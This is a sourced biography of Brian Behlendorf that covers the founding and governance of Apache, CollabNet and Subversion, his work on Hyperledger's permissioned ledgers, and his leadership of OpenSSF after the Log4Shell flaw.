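# Brian Behlendorf: a professional biography from Apache to the Linux Foundation

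## The early web and the founding of Apache

Brian Behlendorf, born in 1973, is an American technologist who co-founded the Apache web server project in 1995. He later led Hyperledger, which develops blockchain software for businesses, and the Open Source Security Foundation. Both are collaborations at the Linux Foundation, a member-funded nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects.

Apache is open-source software, which means its licence lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute its source code. It began as a set of patches, which are small changes to existing code that people can share and apply to their own copies. It then became a fork, a separate project that starts from a copy of another project's code. Its founders split the job of maintainer, the person who reviews changes to an open-source project and decides what goes in. Four years later they set up a neutral host, a nonprofit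 that holds a project's name and rules so that no single company controls it.

### From a rave mailing list to HotWired

Behlendorf got onto the internet in 1991, when he arrived at the University of California, Berkeley, according to his speaker biography for the Apache developers' conference (ApacheCon, *Brian Behlendorf*, 2009). In spring 1992 he started SFRaves, an email list for the rave scene, which drew 35 subscribers in its first 24 hours, according to Electronic Beats' *Tech and Techno*. In a 2000 interview quoted by Michigan Public (2011), he recalled that within a week he had been to a party he learnt about from the list. SFRaves ran through Hyperreal, his online home for rave culture, and Apache's developers later kept their code on the Hyperreal server.

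Behlendorf also found work through music. At a performance, he met Jonathan Steuer, who ran *Wired* magazine's small online division, and Behlendorf built the magazine's first website. EFF, a digital-rights group whose board he later joined, dates that site to 1993. He then became chief engineer of HotWired, a web-only publication that *Wired*'s owners ran separately from the magazine. In WIRED's *‘We Were Wrong’*, an oral history from October 2024, Behlendorf partly admits to putting up the first advertising banner, for AT&T.

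Sources give conflicting dates for HotWired. The ApacheCon biography places it in 1995, which is a year too late. *Rethinking the participatory web* (Stevenson, 2016), which draws on archived emails and interviews, dates the start of the project to spring 1994 and the site's opening to late October that year. One of those emails is a conference report from 30 May 1994, in which Behlendorf was already describing a new kind of publishing.

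Sources disagree on whether Behlendorf co-founded Organic, a web design company, before or after he joined HotWired. Organic's chief executive, Jonathan Nelson, told The Independent's *Network* that he started it at home in November 1993 with three part-time partners. Electronic Beats also places Organic before HotWired, but the ApacheCon biography says Behlendorf started Organic after he grew bored with HotWired. Both could be right if Behlendorf was a part-time partner first and moved over later, but that is a guess. Nelson's date is the most specific, and most of the money was his. Organic took offices in HotWired's building, ran a network cable through a hole in the floor, and did advertising work in exchange for bandwidth.

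### Patches for an abandoned server

A web server is the program that receives a browser's request and sends back the page. In early 1995 the most popular one was httpd, which Rob McCool had written at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. HotWired wanted its readers to register, though Stevenson found that its staff were fighting over the plan shortly before launch. The NCSA server could not handle registration on the scale HotWired needed, so Behlendorf patched it.

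He would ordinarily have sent the fix to McCool, the server's author. But McCool had left NCSA in mid-1994 and development had stalled, as the programmer Roy Fielding recounted in the Apache Group's *The Apache HTTP Server Project* (1997). Site operators were writing their own fixes and swapping them by email.

Swapping patches works badly, and *The User-Developer Convergence*, a thesis on the group's 1995 mailing-list archive, uses an example to show why. Brian fixes a bug in a file and shares the patch. Robert fixes a different bug in his own copy of the original file. Cliff applies Brian's patch, finds a third bug and fixes that. If Robert now wants Cliff's fix, he has to apply Brian's first, and if Brian and Robert changed the same lines, somebody has to merge the two by hand. With dozens of patches in circulation, no two sites ran quite the same server, and people kept fixing bugs that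 others had already fixed.

In February 1995 a few of these operators began discussing by private email how to combine their patches into one code base. Behlendorf offered workspace on Hyperreal, according to Fielding's UC Irvine slide *Once upon a time ... Feb. 1995*. He and Cliff Skolnick, another Organic co-founder, set up a mailing list, shared file space and logins. HotWired and Organic donated the bandwidth and disk space. By the end of the month the group had eight core members: Behlendorf, Fielding, Rob Hartill, David Robinson, Skolnick, Randy Terbush, Robert Thau and Andrew Wilson. Fielding was there and listed the names, so eight is a better figure than the nine implied by EFF's biography, which has Behlendorf founding the group with eight others.

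The fork was friendly. NCSA restarted its own development at about the same time, and two of its programmers joined the list in March as honorary members. Version 0.2, of 18 March, is the first numbered version in the 1995 Apache changelog to name its patch authors. On 27 April Terbush announced version 0.6.2 to the public, in a message that Cybercultural's *1995* reproduces. He named HotWired as a user and listed new features, including a way to check passwords against an indexed database file, which a site with many registered readers would want.

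Over the summer Thau replaced the inherited design with a modular one, so that people could add features without changing the core. Version 1.0 followed on 1 December, and Behlendorf announced it from his Organic address late that evening, California time. His announcement survives (Behlendorf, 1995, *Announcing*), though some later accounts date the release to January 1996.

The Apache Software Foundation says the name "Apache" was chosen out of respect for the Native American nations and denies that it came from the pun on "a patchy server". But the foundation's own history of the project gives the pun as the origin, though only as legend.

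### Voting by email

The members lived in different countries, had other jobs and did not share an employer. In March 1995, Skolnick argued for numbered patches and weekly votes, but Thau worried that formal review would slow the project to NCSA's pace. The group adopted voting and numbering but not the rest of Skolnick's scheme. Hartill and Fielding wrote down the procedure that September in the Apache HTTP Server Project's *Apache voting rules and guidelines*, which Ken Coar revised in 1997.

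A vote of +1 meant yes. For code, it also meant that the voter had applied the patch and seen no bad side effects. A 0 was an abstention. A −1 was a veto, but it was void unless the voter gave a reason. A patch needed three +1 votes and no vetoes.

The sample file name "01.ScriptAliasKaboom.0.8.11.patch" suggests an example of how the rules work. A member might find that a certain setting crashes version 0.8.11.

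1. She fixes her own copy, generates a patch, and uploads it with a header that describes the problem and lists the files affected.
2. Volunteers offer to count the votes and build the next version. They announce a deadline at least three days away.
3. Two members test the patch and vote +1. A third finds that it breaks the server on his operating system and votes −1, with that explanation. Nobody can overrule him, so the others must persuade him or fix the fault.
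4. Someone uploads a corrected patch as 01a. The earlier votes do not carry over. Three members test the new version and vote +1, and nobody objects.
5. After the deadline the builder applies the patch and raises the version number. Members then have at least 24 hours to try the result before its public release. A simple majority settles any objection to releasing it, so one person can block a patch but not a release.

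The proposer of an uncontroversial change could declare "lazy" voting, in which the change was approved if no one vetoed it within 48 hours. There was a faster process for security emergencies.

A quorum of three worked for volunteers who might be away for weeks, and it meant that several people had run each change on their own machines. But the system was fragile. The 1995 archive shows that voting collapsed in May and June, after which Thau alone decided which patches went in. He held a ballot again on 22 August, the first in over a month, and only original members voted, although 33 developers were active on the list. Voting lapsed at least once more, since Fielding's *Process Evolution* (1997) dates another restoration of it to January 1997.

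A vote could not make anyone do the work. In October 1995, Hartill proposed a timetable for version 1.0. He got little response at first, then objections that the code needed more testing, and he gave up before the end of the month. He tried again in November, and this time the others joined in.

Participants gained authority by contributing. Anyone on the mailing list could vote, but by 1997 the group counted only the votes of active members and of people with known expertise in the code at issue. A newcomer had usually contributed for more than six months before a member nominated them, and the voting members then had to approve the nomination unanimously. By November 1997 the group had twenty members, five of them founders. When a change needs consensus, the Apache HTTP Server Project still requires three binding yes votes and no vetoes.

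### How many people built it

In *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development*, Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2000) set out to measure how widely the work on Apache was shared. Fielding drafted a description of the development process, and other core members corrected it. The researchers also wrote scripts to extract data from the developers' email archive (nearly 50,000 messages), the log of code changes and the database of problem reports. They compared the results with data from five commercial telecommunications projects.

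Almost 400 people had contributed code. The top 15 made more than 83% of the changes and wrote 88% of the added lines. Work was less concentrated in the two commercial projects for which the researchers plotted the same curve, where the top 15 made 77% and 46% of the changes to files. The top 15 Apache contributors had a smaller share of repairs, making only 66% of the changes that answered a problem report. About 3,060 people filed 3,975 reports, and most filed just one.

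Whether Apache had fewer defects than the commercial products depends on when counting starts. After release, Apache had 2.64 defects per thousand lines of added code, against 0.1 to 0.7 for the commercial products. But the commercial teams ran system tests before release, and Apache had no such stage. Including the defects found in those tests raises the commercial figures to between 5.7 and 6.9. Apache's users in effect did its system testing, and half of all reports were resolved within a day.

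The study covers only one project, one of its authors helped to found that project, and the commercial products used for comparison are an imperfect match. The participation counts come straight from the archives and do not depend on the comparison. Apache was "governed by its contributors" in the sense that a core of about fifteen people governed it, while a few hundred others helped occasionally and thousands of users reported faults.

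Apache's share of web servers grew from 3.47% in August 1995 to 17.91% in December, according to Netcraft, a company that surveys web servers. Less than a year after the group formed, Apache passed NCSA's server to become the most widely used web server. *Shared Leadership in the Apache Project* reports that by November 1998, Apache and its derivatives ran over 57% of public websites.

### Behlendorf's own part

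Behlendorf wrote some of the early code for this software, but he was not its main author. The changelog lists him among the patch authors for versions 0.2 and 0.4. The study by Mockus and colleagues cannot show how much he wrote, because its log of changes starts in February 1996. Thau created the new architecture, Hartill drove several of the releases, Robinson wrote the documentation for 1.0, and Hartill and Fielding drew up the voting rules.

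The ApacheCon biography is a series of jokes at Behlendorf's expense. It calls his coding skills "pretty weak" and describes his real job as "sysadmin to the stars", guarding the root password and the keys to the server room. Jokes are poor evidence, but eight years earlier, in *Linux.com Interview* (Hayes, 2001), he had seriously called himself "not the world's best programmer" and said it was a good thing that he no longer touched the code.

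Behlendorf recruited people, ran the machine and the mailing list with Skolnick, and found the bandwidth. Thau was already collecting patches on his own site, so developers might have pooled their patches without Behlendorf. But they did it on Behlendorf's server, which the project was still using in 1997.

### A legal body

By the late 1990s, more than half the web depended on software from a group with no legal existence. The group could not sign a contract or hold money, and anyone with a grievance against the software could sue the volunteers personally. There was also no owner to stop others from misusing the Apache name. Meanwhile, companies wanted to contribute, and IBM was ready to supply code and a team of programmers.

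In response, the members formed the Apache Software Foundation (ASF), a nonprofit corporation. The ASF's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (1999) record that its directors set 1 June 1999 as the official date of incorporation. At the same meeting, the directors worried about looking as if they were "selling out". They also dropped a plan for IBM to reimburse the members' incorporation expenses after Fielding objected to giving IBM his Social Security number. The foundation would cover the expenses itself.

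The Apache Software Foundation announced its formation on 30 June 1999, when its software ran over 61% of public websites. It admitted only individuals as members, inviting them on the strength of their technical work. A company could pay its staff to write Apache code, but this did not give the company a vote. Each project made its own technical decisions, while the foundation handled legal matters, finances and the Apache name.

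Behlendorf was the first president of the Apache Software Foundation and held the post for a little over three years. He told Hayes in August 2001 that he spent about ten hours a week on the job, mostly smoothing relations among developers and with the companies investing in Apache. The foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2002) record that on 21 August 2002 the directors elected Dirk-Willem van Gulik over him by majority vote. Later in the meeting, the board approved up to $8,000 for a disk array that Behlendorf requested for the Apache servers, which were by then at CollabNet, the company he had started in 1999.

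## Open-source methods in business, government and blockchain

On 25 January 1999 Behlendorf went to work for the publisher Tim O'Reilly, according to Linux Today's *Linux Magazine*. His job was to find business models for open source. He had decided that he could not afford to work only on Apache for the rest of his life, and that its developers' way of cooperating could be useful well beyond a web server. Over the next two decades he tried to apply it in companies, government departments and shared business records.

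### The case to companies

O'Reilly's firm published the book *Open Sources* the same month. Behlendorf's chapter, *Open Source as a Business Strategy* (1999), addressed sceptical managers' question of why they should spend money on code that a competitor could use for free.

He began his answer with platforms, by which he meant any interface that other people's software depends on, such as the Windows programming routines or HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers share. A company that owns a platform can raise its prices, and its customers must pay or bear the cost of moving. Rival products that follow a common standard give some protection, but a competitor can buy one and take it off the market, which nobody can do to an open-source version.

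Behlendorf gave an example from Apache. In December 1996 AOL changed the servers its customers used to reach the web, and those customers began to get error messages from sites running Apache 1.2. AOL's engineers thought Apache was misusing HTTP. Roy Fielding showed the other Apache developers that it was not, so they kept the default behaviour, published an account of the dispute and offered an unofficial patch to sites that could not wait. AOL fixed its software, but Apache already ran on 40% of web servers, and a less popular open-source server might not have had the same leverage.

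The chapter also gives the example of a hypothetical database company that earns 40% of its revenue from the database and 60% from support, consulting, add-on tools and training. If the company gives the database away, it loses the 40%. But if twice as many people then use the database and buy the extras at the old rate, income from extras doubles and total revenue rises by a fifth. Behlendorf thought it more likely that the number of users would triple or quadruple and a smaller share of them would buy extras. The arithmetic is correct, but he made up the inputs. To break even, the company needs its income from extras to grow by two thirds, and he had no data to show that it would.

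He advised companies to order their products from infrastructure to end-user applications and choose a dividing point. They would release the products on the infrastructure side as open source and sell the rest. He warned them against selling a closed-source connector between two popular open-source programs, because users would eventually write their own.

Behlendorf listed five jobs that a modest project needs done before anyone writes a new feature: running the servers, checking incoming code, sorting bug reports, writing documentation and recruiting. He put the total at almost three full-time people, although the weekly hours he gave add up to 80 or 85, which is nearer two. Apache's licence lets companies keep their improvements private, so a company that does most of the work may stop sharing it. Behlendorf wrote that he had no "magic bullet" for that problem.

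Behlendorf made a broader argument in a 2000 email to the software developer Dave Winer. "The world needs less software", he wrote, because complexity was software's biggest problem and writing less software was the only way to attack it. When Netcraft asked him in May 2004 how that had gone, he said it had gone very poorly. He said there were dozens of programs for running wikis, and some could have been great if a few of their developers had joined forces. Each developer had instead found it easier to start again than to learn somebody else's code, leaving users to work out the differences. He then partly took back the criticism, saying that overlapping projects might be healthy, like the variety of Darwin's finches, as long as each could sustain itself.

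### CollabNet and Subversion

CollabNet, which Behlendorf founded with O'Reilly & Associates in 1999, sold a service based on Apache's working habits. For a regular fee per user, it hosted the kinds of tools open-source developers used (a shared store of code, a bug database, archived mailing lists) under a single login. In an email to Subversion users, *Collabnet's Open-Source business model* (2005), Behlendorf said Sun used the service for OpenOffice.org, an open-source office suite, while other customers used it for private code or joint projects with contractors. CollabNet also sold advice on running such communities. It gave away much of the underlying software and kept the layer on top proprietary, much as his chapter had recommended.

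The company nearly failed in 2001, when customers cancelled a series of orders after the September 11 attacks, and it cut its staff by a third. Behlendorf told Netcraft that monthly fees from existing customers had saved it. In 2003 it merged with Enlite Technologies, whose engineers were mostly in Chennai. He credited open-source habits, such as doing as much as possible by email, with making the combined team work.

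Subversion, the best-known project CollabNet funded, is a version-control system, which keeps the history of a set of files. A developer takes a copy from a central server, edits it and sends the changes back. The server stores them as a new numbered revision, so anyone can see who changed what or return to the version before a mistake. The system merges edits to different parts of the same file and flags a conflict when two people change the same lines. Apache's founders had done much of this work by hand in early 1995.

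The usual free tool for the job was CVS. It could corrupt old files without anyone noticing until they tried to retrieve them, as the early Subversion developer Brian Fitzpatrick recalled in a statement from the Apache Software Foundation (2020). CollabNet could have licensed a commercial replacement, but Behlendorf told Tim Anderson, in *Behlendorf on Open Source*, that he wanted something developers would use and trust as widely as CVS. He thought the job needed thirty programmers, but he could afford only three. He hired Karl Fogel, who had written a book on CVS, and two others to build both the core of the code and a community.

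Subversion 1.0 came out in February 2004 after about three and a half years of development, when it already had some 2,000 public installations. In the release announcement, Fogel (2004) thanked volunteers around the world and noted that CollabNet was still paying for only three or four full-time developers. CollabNet used an Apache licence so that customers could support the software themselves if the company failed. Behlendorf wrote in 2005 that the investment had been repaid "in spades", though he gave no figures and doubted that anyone could measure the return objectively.

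CollabNet paid for much of the core work on Subversion, but Behlendorf said it did not dictate the project's direction. He contrasted this with MySQL and JBoss, companies that hired the main developers of their software and set its future plans. In November 2009 Subversion's developers applied to join the Apache Software Foundation (ASF). The ASF's president said the developers had long modelled themselves on Apache, including its voting structure (Apache Software Foundation, 2009). Subversion became a full Apache project on 17 February 2010, according to the ASF's *Subversion Project Incubation Status*.

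Most open-source developers have since moved to Git, which gives every developer the full history and needs no central server. Behlendorf had heard the argument for such systems in 2004, but he told Anderson that CollabNet's corporate customers wanted all their code in one place, where they could back it up and control who saw it. In 2016 he was asking some of the same kinds of customers to give up central control of their records.

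### Washington, Geneva and venture capital

After eight years as CollabNet's chief technology officer, Behlendorf advised Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign on technology. He then worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on plans for open access to data, and advised the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on two open-source projects for exchanging health records, as the EFF recounted when he joined its board. He told Gordon Haff in *Hyperledger's Brian Behlendorf on starting Apache, foundations, and blockchain* (2019) that he spent about a year each at the White House and HHS.

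CONNECT was one of the health projects. More than 20 federal agencies had agreed in 2008 to link their health systems, and they built one shared program instead of one each. An agency or hospital keeps its own records and runs CONNECT as a gateway, which sends and answers requests in a standard, secure format. The Social Security Administration, for instance, could request a patient's file from a regional network in Virginia. The official in charge said the idea was "not to create a large database", as Health Imaging's *Panel* reported. David Riley led CONNECT, and Behlendorf advised it on collaboration.

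The Direct Project handled a simpler case, in which one doctor sends a record to another whose address they already know. It produced a standard for secure messages, similar to encrypted email. Arien Malec coordinated the work, and Behlendorf championed it inside HHS. When participants proposed rival standards, they held a "bake-off" to choose between them, according to *Lessons from an Open Source Legend* (Lewitanski, 2013). Behlendorf estimated that perhaps 15 core programmers wrote code and 40 people contributed to the wiki, while 1,500 followed the discussion by email. Work on Apache had been similarly concentrated. Lewitanski wrote that the standard had become the default for sending medical records, but the post followed a talk by Behlendorf and cites no usage figures.

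In 2011 he became chief technology officer of the World Economic Forum. The Berkman Klein Center says he held the post for two years. The EFF described him as an adviser to the Forum by February 2013, so he can have held the post for about two years at most, although Lewitanski still called him its chief technology officer that July.

From 2014 he was a managing director at Mithril Capital, a technology investment firm in San Francisco. He told Linux Voice in *Interview Brian Behlendorf* that he was looking for companies that could help people trust the technology they used. He thought consumers wanted this even when they did not say so.

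### One transaction on a permissioned ledger

The Linux Foundation (2016) announced on 19 May 2016 that Behlendorf would become executive director of Hyperledger. It was his first salaried job at an open-source organisation. He told Haff that the use of blockchain that first interested him was land registration in poorer countries.

Hyperledger's developers mostly build permissioned ledgers, which are shared, tamper-evident records that only approved organisations may write to. For example, a coffee exporter, a shipping line, an importer and the importer's bank might share a ledger that runs on Fabric, the most widely used Hyperledger software. Each would have its own copy and a digital certificate that identifies it to the others.

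The exporter wants to transfer ownership of a container of coffee to the importer, so its software sends the proposed transfer to the shipping line and the bank. Their computers run the same agreed program, check against their own copies of the ledger that the exporter owns the container, and sign the result, but they don't update the ledger yet. The exporter's software then sends the signed transfer to an ordering service, which puts it in sequence with other transactions and groups them into a block. All four companies' computers receive the block, check that the right parties have signed and that the ownership record has not changed in the meantime, and then update their copies. If the exporter tries to sell the same container twice, the second sale fails that last check.

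Each block also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If the shipping line later alters an old entry in its own copy, the fingerprints stop matching and the other companies can tell. According to *Hyperledger Fabric* (2018), the design is new in that it separates running a transaction from agreeing on its order. The members decide in advance whose signatures a transaction needs.

Because anyone can join Bitcoin anonymously, the network stops cheats from rewriting the record by having computers compete to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of electricity. The winner adds the next block and earns new bitcoins. A transaction can take ten minutes to go through. A permissioned ledger is open only to approved members, who know each other and can sue each other, so they do not need the puzzle or a coin to reward those who solve it.

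In October 2016, Behlendorf said, "You'll never see a Hyperledger coin" (Kerner, 2016, *Hyperledger Blockchain Project Is Not About Bitcoin*). He argued that a currency would bring political trouble. He repeated the promise in early 2020 (Ledger Insights, *Hyperledger’s Behlendorf on embracing Ethereum, why enterprise blockchain will be permissioned indefinitely*). The promise covered only the project itself, so users were free to issue tokens with its software, and several central banks tested digital currencies on it. In 2019, Hyperledger also accepted Besu, a program that can run on the public Ethereum network, which has its own coin.

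### Growth, and more software

Thirty firms founded Hyperledger with the Linux Foundation in December 2015, according to *Hyperledger is almost six years old, but who's counting* (Palatnick, 2021). Two months after Behlendorf's appointment, it had more than 60 members (Hyperledger, 2016). It had started with two code bases, one from IBM and one from Intel. By December 2021, weeks after he left, it had over 200 members and 18 projects (Linux Foundation, 2021). These are the organisation's own figures, and they don't show how many ledgers were in daily use.

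Behlendorf had asked the members early on whether they wanted a single design, as Linux has, or several competing ones, and they chose several. By 2020 there were six ledger systems, and he doubted there was room for a seventh. Having so many is somewhat at odds with "less software", though it fits his second thoughts about finches in 2004.

The ASF's members are individuals, while Hyperledger's were mostly companies. Behlendorf described the Linux Foundation to Haff as more of an industrial consortium. Like Apache, Hyperledger was open to new projects, but its backers were the firms that hoped to sell or use the results.

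### Why not use a database?

If the members of a network trust somebody to approve who joins, that person or organization could run an ordinary database for them. Princeton CITP's *“Private blockchain” is just a confusing name for a shared database* makes this objection in its title. Gerard (2018), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, accepted that tamper-evident records are useful and deserve wider use, but thought distributing them among the members was largely superfluous because there is nearly always a central administrator whom everyone trusts. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2019), saw no reason to run a private blockchain except "to ride on the blockchain hype". Even if a ledger shows that nobody has altered an entry, it cannot show that the entry was accurate, for example that a container recorded as holding coffee really does.

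Behlendorf conceded part of this. He told Haff in 2019 that a network running entirely on one vendor's machines might as well use a central database, and a year later he told Ledger Insights that many permissioned networks were still too centralised. He thought it reasonable for one technology company to get a network started, but once it was in service, members and competing suppliers should be able to run their own nodes, the computers that hold copies of the ledger and check transactions. His main reply came in his farewell post, *Passing the Baton* (2021), where he wrote that it is too easy to let someone "trusted" run a big central database and ignore the business, political and social costs of having to trust them. The disagreement is largely about how often a group of organisations can find an operator they are all willing to rely on.

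Bakong, a payment system that the National Bank of Cambodia launched in 2020, shows that a permissioned ledger can work at national scale. It runs on Iroha, another Hyperledger ledger, and was still in service in 2025. It lets people without bank accounts pay by phone and makes transfers between banks cheaper. But Cambodia may not have needed a permissioned ledger, because its banks already answer to the central bank, which could have run a conventional database for them.

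TradeLens seemed to suit Behlendorf's argument better, because shipping lines compete and have no central bank overseeing them. The shipping line Maersk built it with IBM, on Fabric, so that carriers, ports and customs offices could share shipping records. According to the Linux Foundation, TradeLens had more than 300 participating organisations and had tracked over 42 million container shipments by the end of 2021. In November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced its closure. Maersk said that the platform worked, but that it was not commercially viable and the industry-wide cooperation it needed had not come about.

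The software did not fail, but sharing the ledger was not enough to make the industry commit to a platform that one of its largest competitors had built. A plain database under the same owners would probably have met the same resistance. Ownership may have mattered more than the technology. The Global Shipping Business Network, which other carriers and port operators own, also runs on Fabric, and Palatnick credited it in 2021 with handling one in three of the world's containers. In these cases, the critics have the stronger argument about technology. Behlendorf was right that organisations are wary of a central operator, but a ledger does not remove the need for a neutral host, which Apache's developers had set up with a legal charter and no blockchain.

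Behlendorf left Hyperledger in October 2021 to run the Open Source Security Foundation. Daniela Barbosa, who had led Hyperledger alongside him for four years, replaced him. In 2024 the Linux Foundation merged Hyperledger into a larger body, LF Decentralized Trust, led by Barbosa.

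## Leading the Open Source Security Foundation

Companies formed the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in 2020 and housed it at the Linux Foundation. On 13 October 2021, the Linux Foundation announced Behlendorf as OpenSSF's general manager in *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments* (2021). Members such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase had pledged the $10 million.

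OpenSSF works on the software supply chain, which is all the outside code, tools and people a piece of software depends on. The average piece of software contains 180 open-source packages, according to figures from the security company Sonatype that Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### One flaw in many products

In December 2021, eight weeks after Behlendorf's appointment, a flaw called Log4Shell became public. It was in Log4j, a small library that Java programs use to record events such as failed logins. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintained the library. If a log entry contained text in a certain format, Log4j treated the text as an instruction, contacted the internet address in it and could run whatever code came back. An attacker only had to enter the text where a program would log it, such as a username box.

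A hospital, for example, might have bought a booking system whose maker had built in a search engine that used Log4j. Neither the hospital nor the maker had chosen Log4j, and they might not have known they had it. Thousands of organisations had to search for copies, often inside products they had bought.

Companies that depend on open source code tend to underfund it because they benefit whether or not they pay. Suppose a $200,000 security review of a library would save each of 1,000 companies $1,000 in expected clean-up costs. Together they would save $1 million, but a company that paid for the review alone would lose $199,000. Congressman Bill Foster called this a free-rider problem and a "tragedy of the commons" at a May 2022 hearing, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Securing the Digital Commons* (2023). He added that some companies need a given package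 more than others do, which makes it hard to split the bill. Many also had no list of the packages they used, so they could not know which ones to support.

Foster also recalled that Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had prompted a burst of spending and concern before interest waned.

### The case to Congress

On 13 January 2022 the White House's National Security Council led a meeting of officials, companies and open-source foundations. They discussed how to prevent flaws, find and fix them, and get the fixes to users faster. Behlendorf testified on 11 May at Foster's hearing before two subcommittees of the House science committee.

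Behlendorf wanted more work done "upstream", in the original project, instead of separately in each product that uses it. "You fix a hole once and everybody benefits", he told the subcommittees. However, only users who install the fix benefit. Nearly four years after the Log4Shell flaw was disclosed, the vulnerable version still made up 13% of Log4j downloads, OpenSSF's chief security architect told Cybersecurity Dive.

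In written testimony for OpenSSF (2022), Behlendorf asked the government to act like any other large user of open-source software. He said agencies should let their technical staff join the security teams of important projects and should publish the results of any review they paid for. He also said they should give grants to services that open-source developers were already building, rather than set up rival ones.

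He then listed six things worth funding: training in secure programming, ways to measure risk, digital signatures, code in languages that prevent memory errors, outside code reviews, and better security in the tools that build and distribute software. He put the average cost of a review at $150,000 to $250,000, so reviewing 200 projects a year would cost $30 million to $50 million.

Behlendorf did not estimate how much risk this would remove. "Clear metrics for progress are elusive", he wrote, because nobody had a clear way to measure the risk in software. He also thought none of the six would achieve much alone. That makes his case hard to test, since a supporter can blame disappointing results on the parts nobody funded.

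### The Mobilization Plan

The day after the hearing, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF hosted a second meeting in Washington, with over 90 executives from 37 companies as well as government officials. There they released OpenSSF's *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022). It thanks nearly 80 people, Behlendorf among them, so it is not his own work. (The press release calls him executive director, but he had signed his testimony three days earlier as general manager.)

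The plan had ten "streams" of work and would cost about $150 million over two years, give or take 50%. Most of the outcomes in this table come from OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023*, which conceded that the plan had "faced headwinds".

| Stream | Year 1 ($m) | Year 2 ($m) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training for developers | 4.5 | 3.5 | About 20,000 enrolments by August 2023; other proposals still lacked funding |
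| 2. Public risk ratings for 10,000 components | 3.5 | 3.9 | A prototype by 2023 |
| 3. Digital signatures | 13 | 4 | Sigstore opened for general use in October 2022 |
| 4. Rewrites in memory-safe languages | 5.5 | 2 | Amazon helped with some, but many found few users, according to Cybersecurity Dive |
| 5. Emergency response team | 2.75 | 3 | Still a proposal in 2023 |
| 6. Scanning tools and expert help | 15 | 11 | Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, did some similar work |
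| 7. Outside reviews of up to 200 projects a year | 11 | 42 | At least six reviews by 2023 |
| 8. Data on which components matter most | 1.85 | 2.05 | OpenSSF planned a new census of components |
| 9. Lists of the components in each product | 3.2 | No estimate | OpenSSF paid for improvements to one tool |
| 10. Build tools and package repositories | 8.1 | 8.1 | The main Python repository began to require two-factor login |

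The total omits the second-year cost of stream 9 and an extra one-off $10 million for signatures that appears in the plan's text.

Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged over $30 million (Linux Foundation, 2022), about a fifth of the total. In early 2023 Behlendorf said in TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023) that the companies had not handed over cash. He compared the plan to an entrepreneur's first business plan and said its contributors had produced it in about three weeks. He had hoped that insurers and others would also contribute, but this was taking a long time.

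The emergency response team was to have 30 to 40 experts whom projects could call on in a crisis. OpenSSF (2022) created an online workspace for the team that July, but as of December 2024 nobody had changed its files since January. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a shared response team as part of Akrites, a new effort with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others.

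Aeva Black helped with the plan while at Microsoft and later led open-source security work at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Black told Cybersecurity Dive that the companies had not delivered as much as they promised, and that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 several of them moved developers from open-source security to AI. Microsoft did not dispute this account but said it was still deeply involved, and Amazon said it was investing more than it had just after Log4Shell. The article gives no total for what the companies paid. The US government's work on open-source security shrank under President Trump.

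On 10 May 2023, OpenSSF (2023) announced that Omkhar Arasaratnam, a security executive who had worked at Google and JPMorgan Chase, would replace Behlendorf as general manager. Behlendorf became chief technology officer and said he looked forward to spending more time on technical, community and policy problems. It is unclear exactly when he left that post.

### Sigstore and Scorecard

Behlendorf promoted two of OpenSSF's best-known tools, Scorecard and Sigstore, both of which predate his time there. Scorecard dates from November 2020, and the Linux Foundation announced Sigstore in March 2021. He recommended Sigstore to Congress, and he told TechTarget that a rise in the average Scorecard result across a million projects would be one way to measure success.

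Sigstore lets users check who released a piece of software and whether anyone has altered it since. Older systems required developers to guard a secret key for years, and many did not bother. Sigstore works like this:

1. The developer logs in with an existing account, for example at GitHub or Google. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new signing key and expires after ten minutes.
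2. The developer's computer calculates a digital fingerprint of the release, signs it with the key and throws the key away, so nobody can steal it later.
3. Sigstore puts the signature and certificate in a public log, where any later change would be detectable.
4. The user's computer calculates the fingerprint of the file it has downloaded. It checks that this matches the signature, that the certificate names the expected developer, and that the signing took place before the certificate expired.

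If an attacker breaks into the download site and swaps the file, the last step fails. By mid-2023 the log held over 32 million entries from more than 17,000 projects, according to OpenSSF. The plan's target was 1,000 of the 10,000 most important projects, but OpenSSF did not report how many of the projects in the log were among those 10,000.

Scorecard rates a project's habits by checking its public files and history. Each check gets a score from 0 to 10, and the overall score is an average that gives more weight to checks for more serious risks. For example, a project might score 10 for having no dangerous automated scripts (weight 10), 4 for reviewing changes before accepting them (weight 7.5) and 0 for not explaining how to report a flaw privately (weight 5). Its score on those three checks would be (100 + 30 + 0) ÷ 22.5, or about 5.8. A high score does not show that the code is safe,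 because careful developers can still make a serious mistake.

### More work for unpaid maintainers

A volunteer whose project gets a low score may hear from companies that want a higher one. To raise the score, the volunteer has to write a security policy, set up tests and find somebody to review changes, while the companies get the benefit. The Mobilization Plan warned that measures which put extra burdens on developers would have trouble catching on. It also quoted Eric Brewer of Google as saying that once defects are found, "we usually struggle to get them fixed."

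OpenSSF's main response was to fund the organisations behind important projects directly. It did this through Alpha-Omega, which began in February 2022, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Microsoft and Google funded it, and Amazon joined later. The "Alpha" half pays for security staff, and the "Omega" half looks for flaws across thousands of projects. Behlendorf told TechTarget that Alpha-Omega had raised $7.5 million in 2022 and granted about $2 million to groups such as the Python Software Foundation. He hoped these groups would see the value of a security team and eventually pay for one themselves. Alpha-Omega's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) records ten more grants, worth almost $3 million, to eight organisations.

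*Grantee Outcomes By Investment 2023* (2024), Alpha-Omega's report on its own grants, describes a project, apparently Node.js, that went from reacting to security problems to preventing them after it got a paid engineer. The report also supports Brewer's complaint, because maintainers in another effort had so far merged fixes for only 25 of 79 security bugs.

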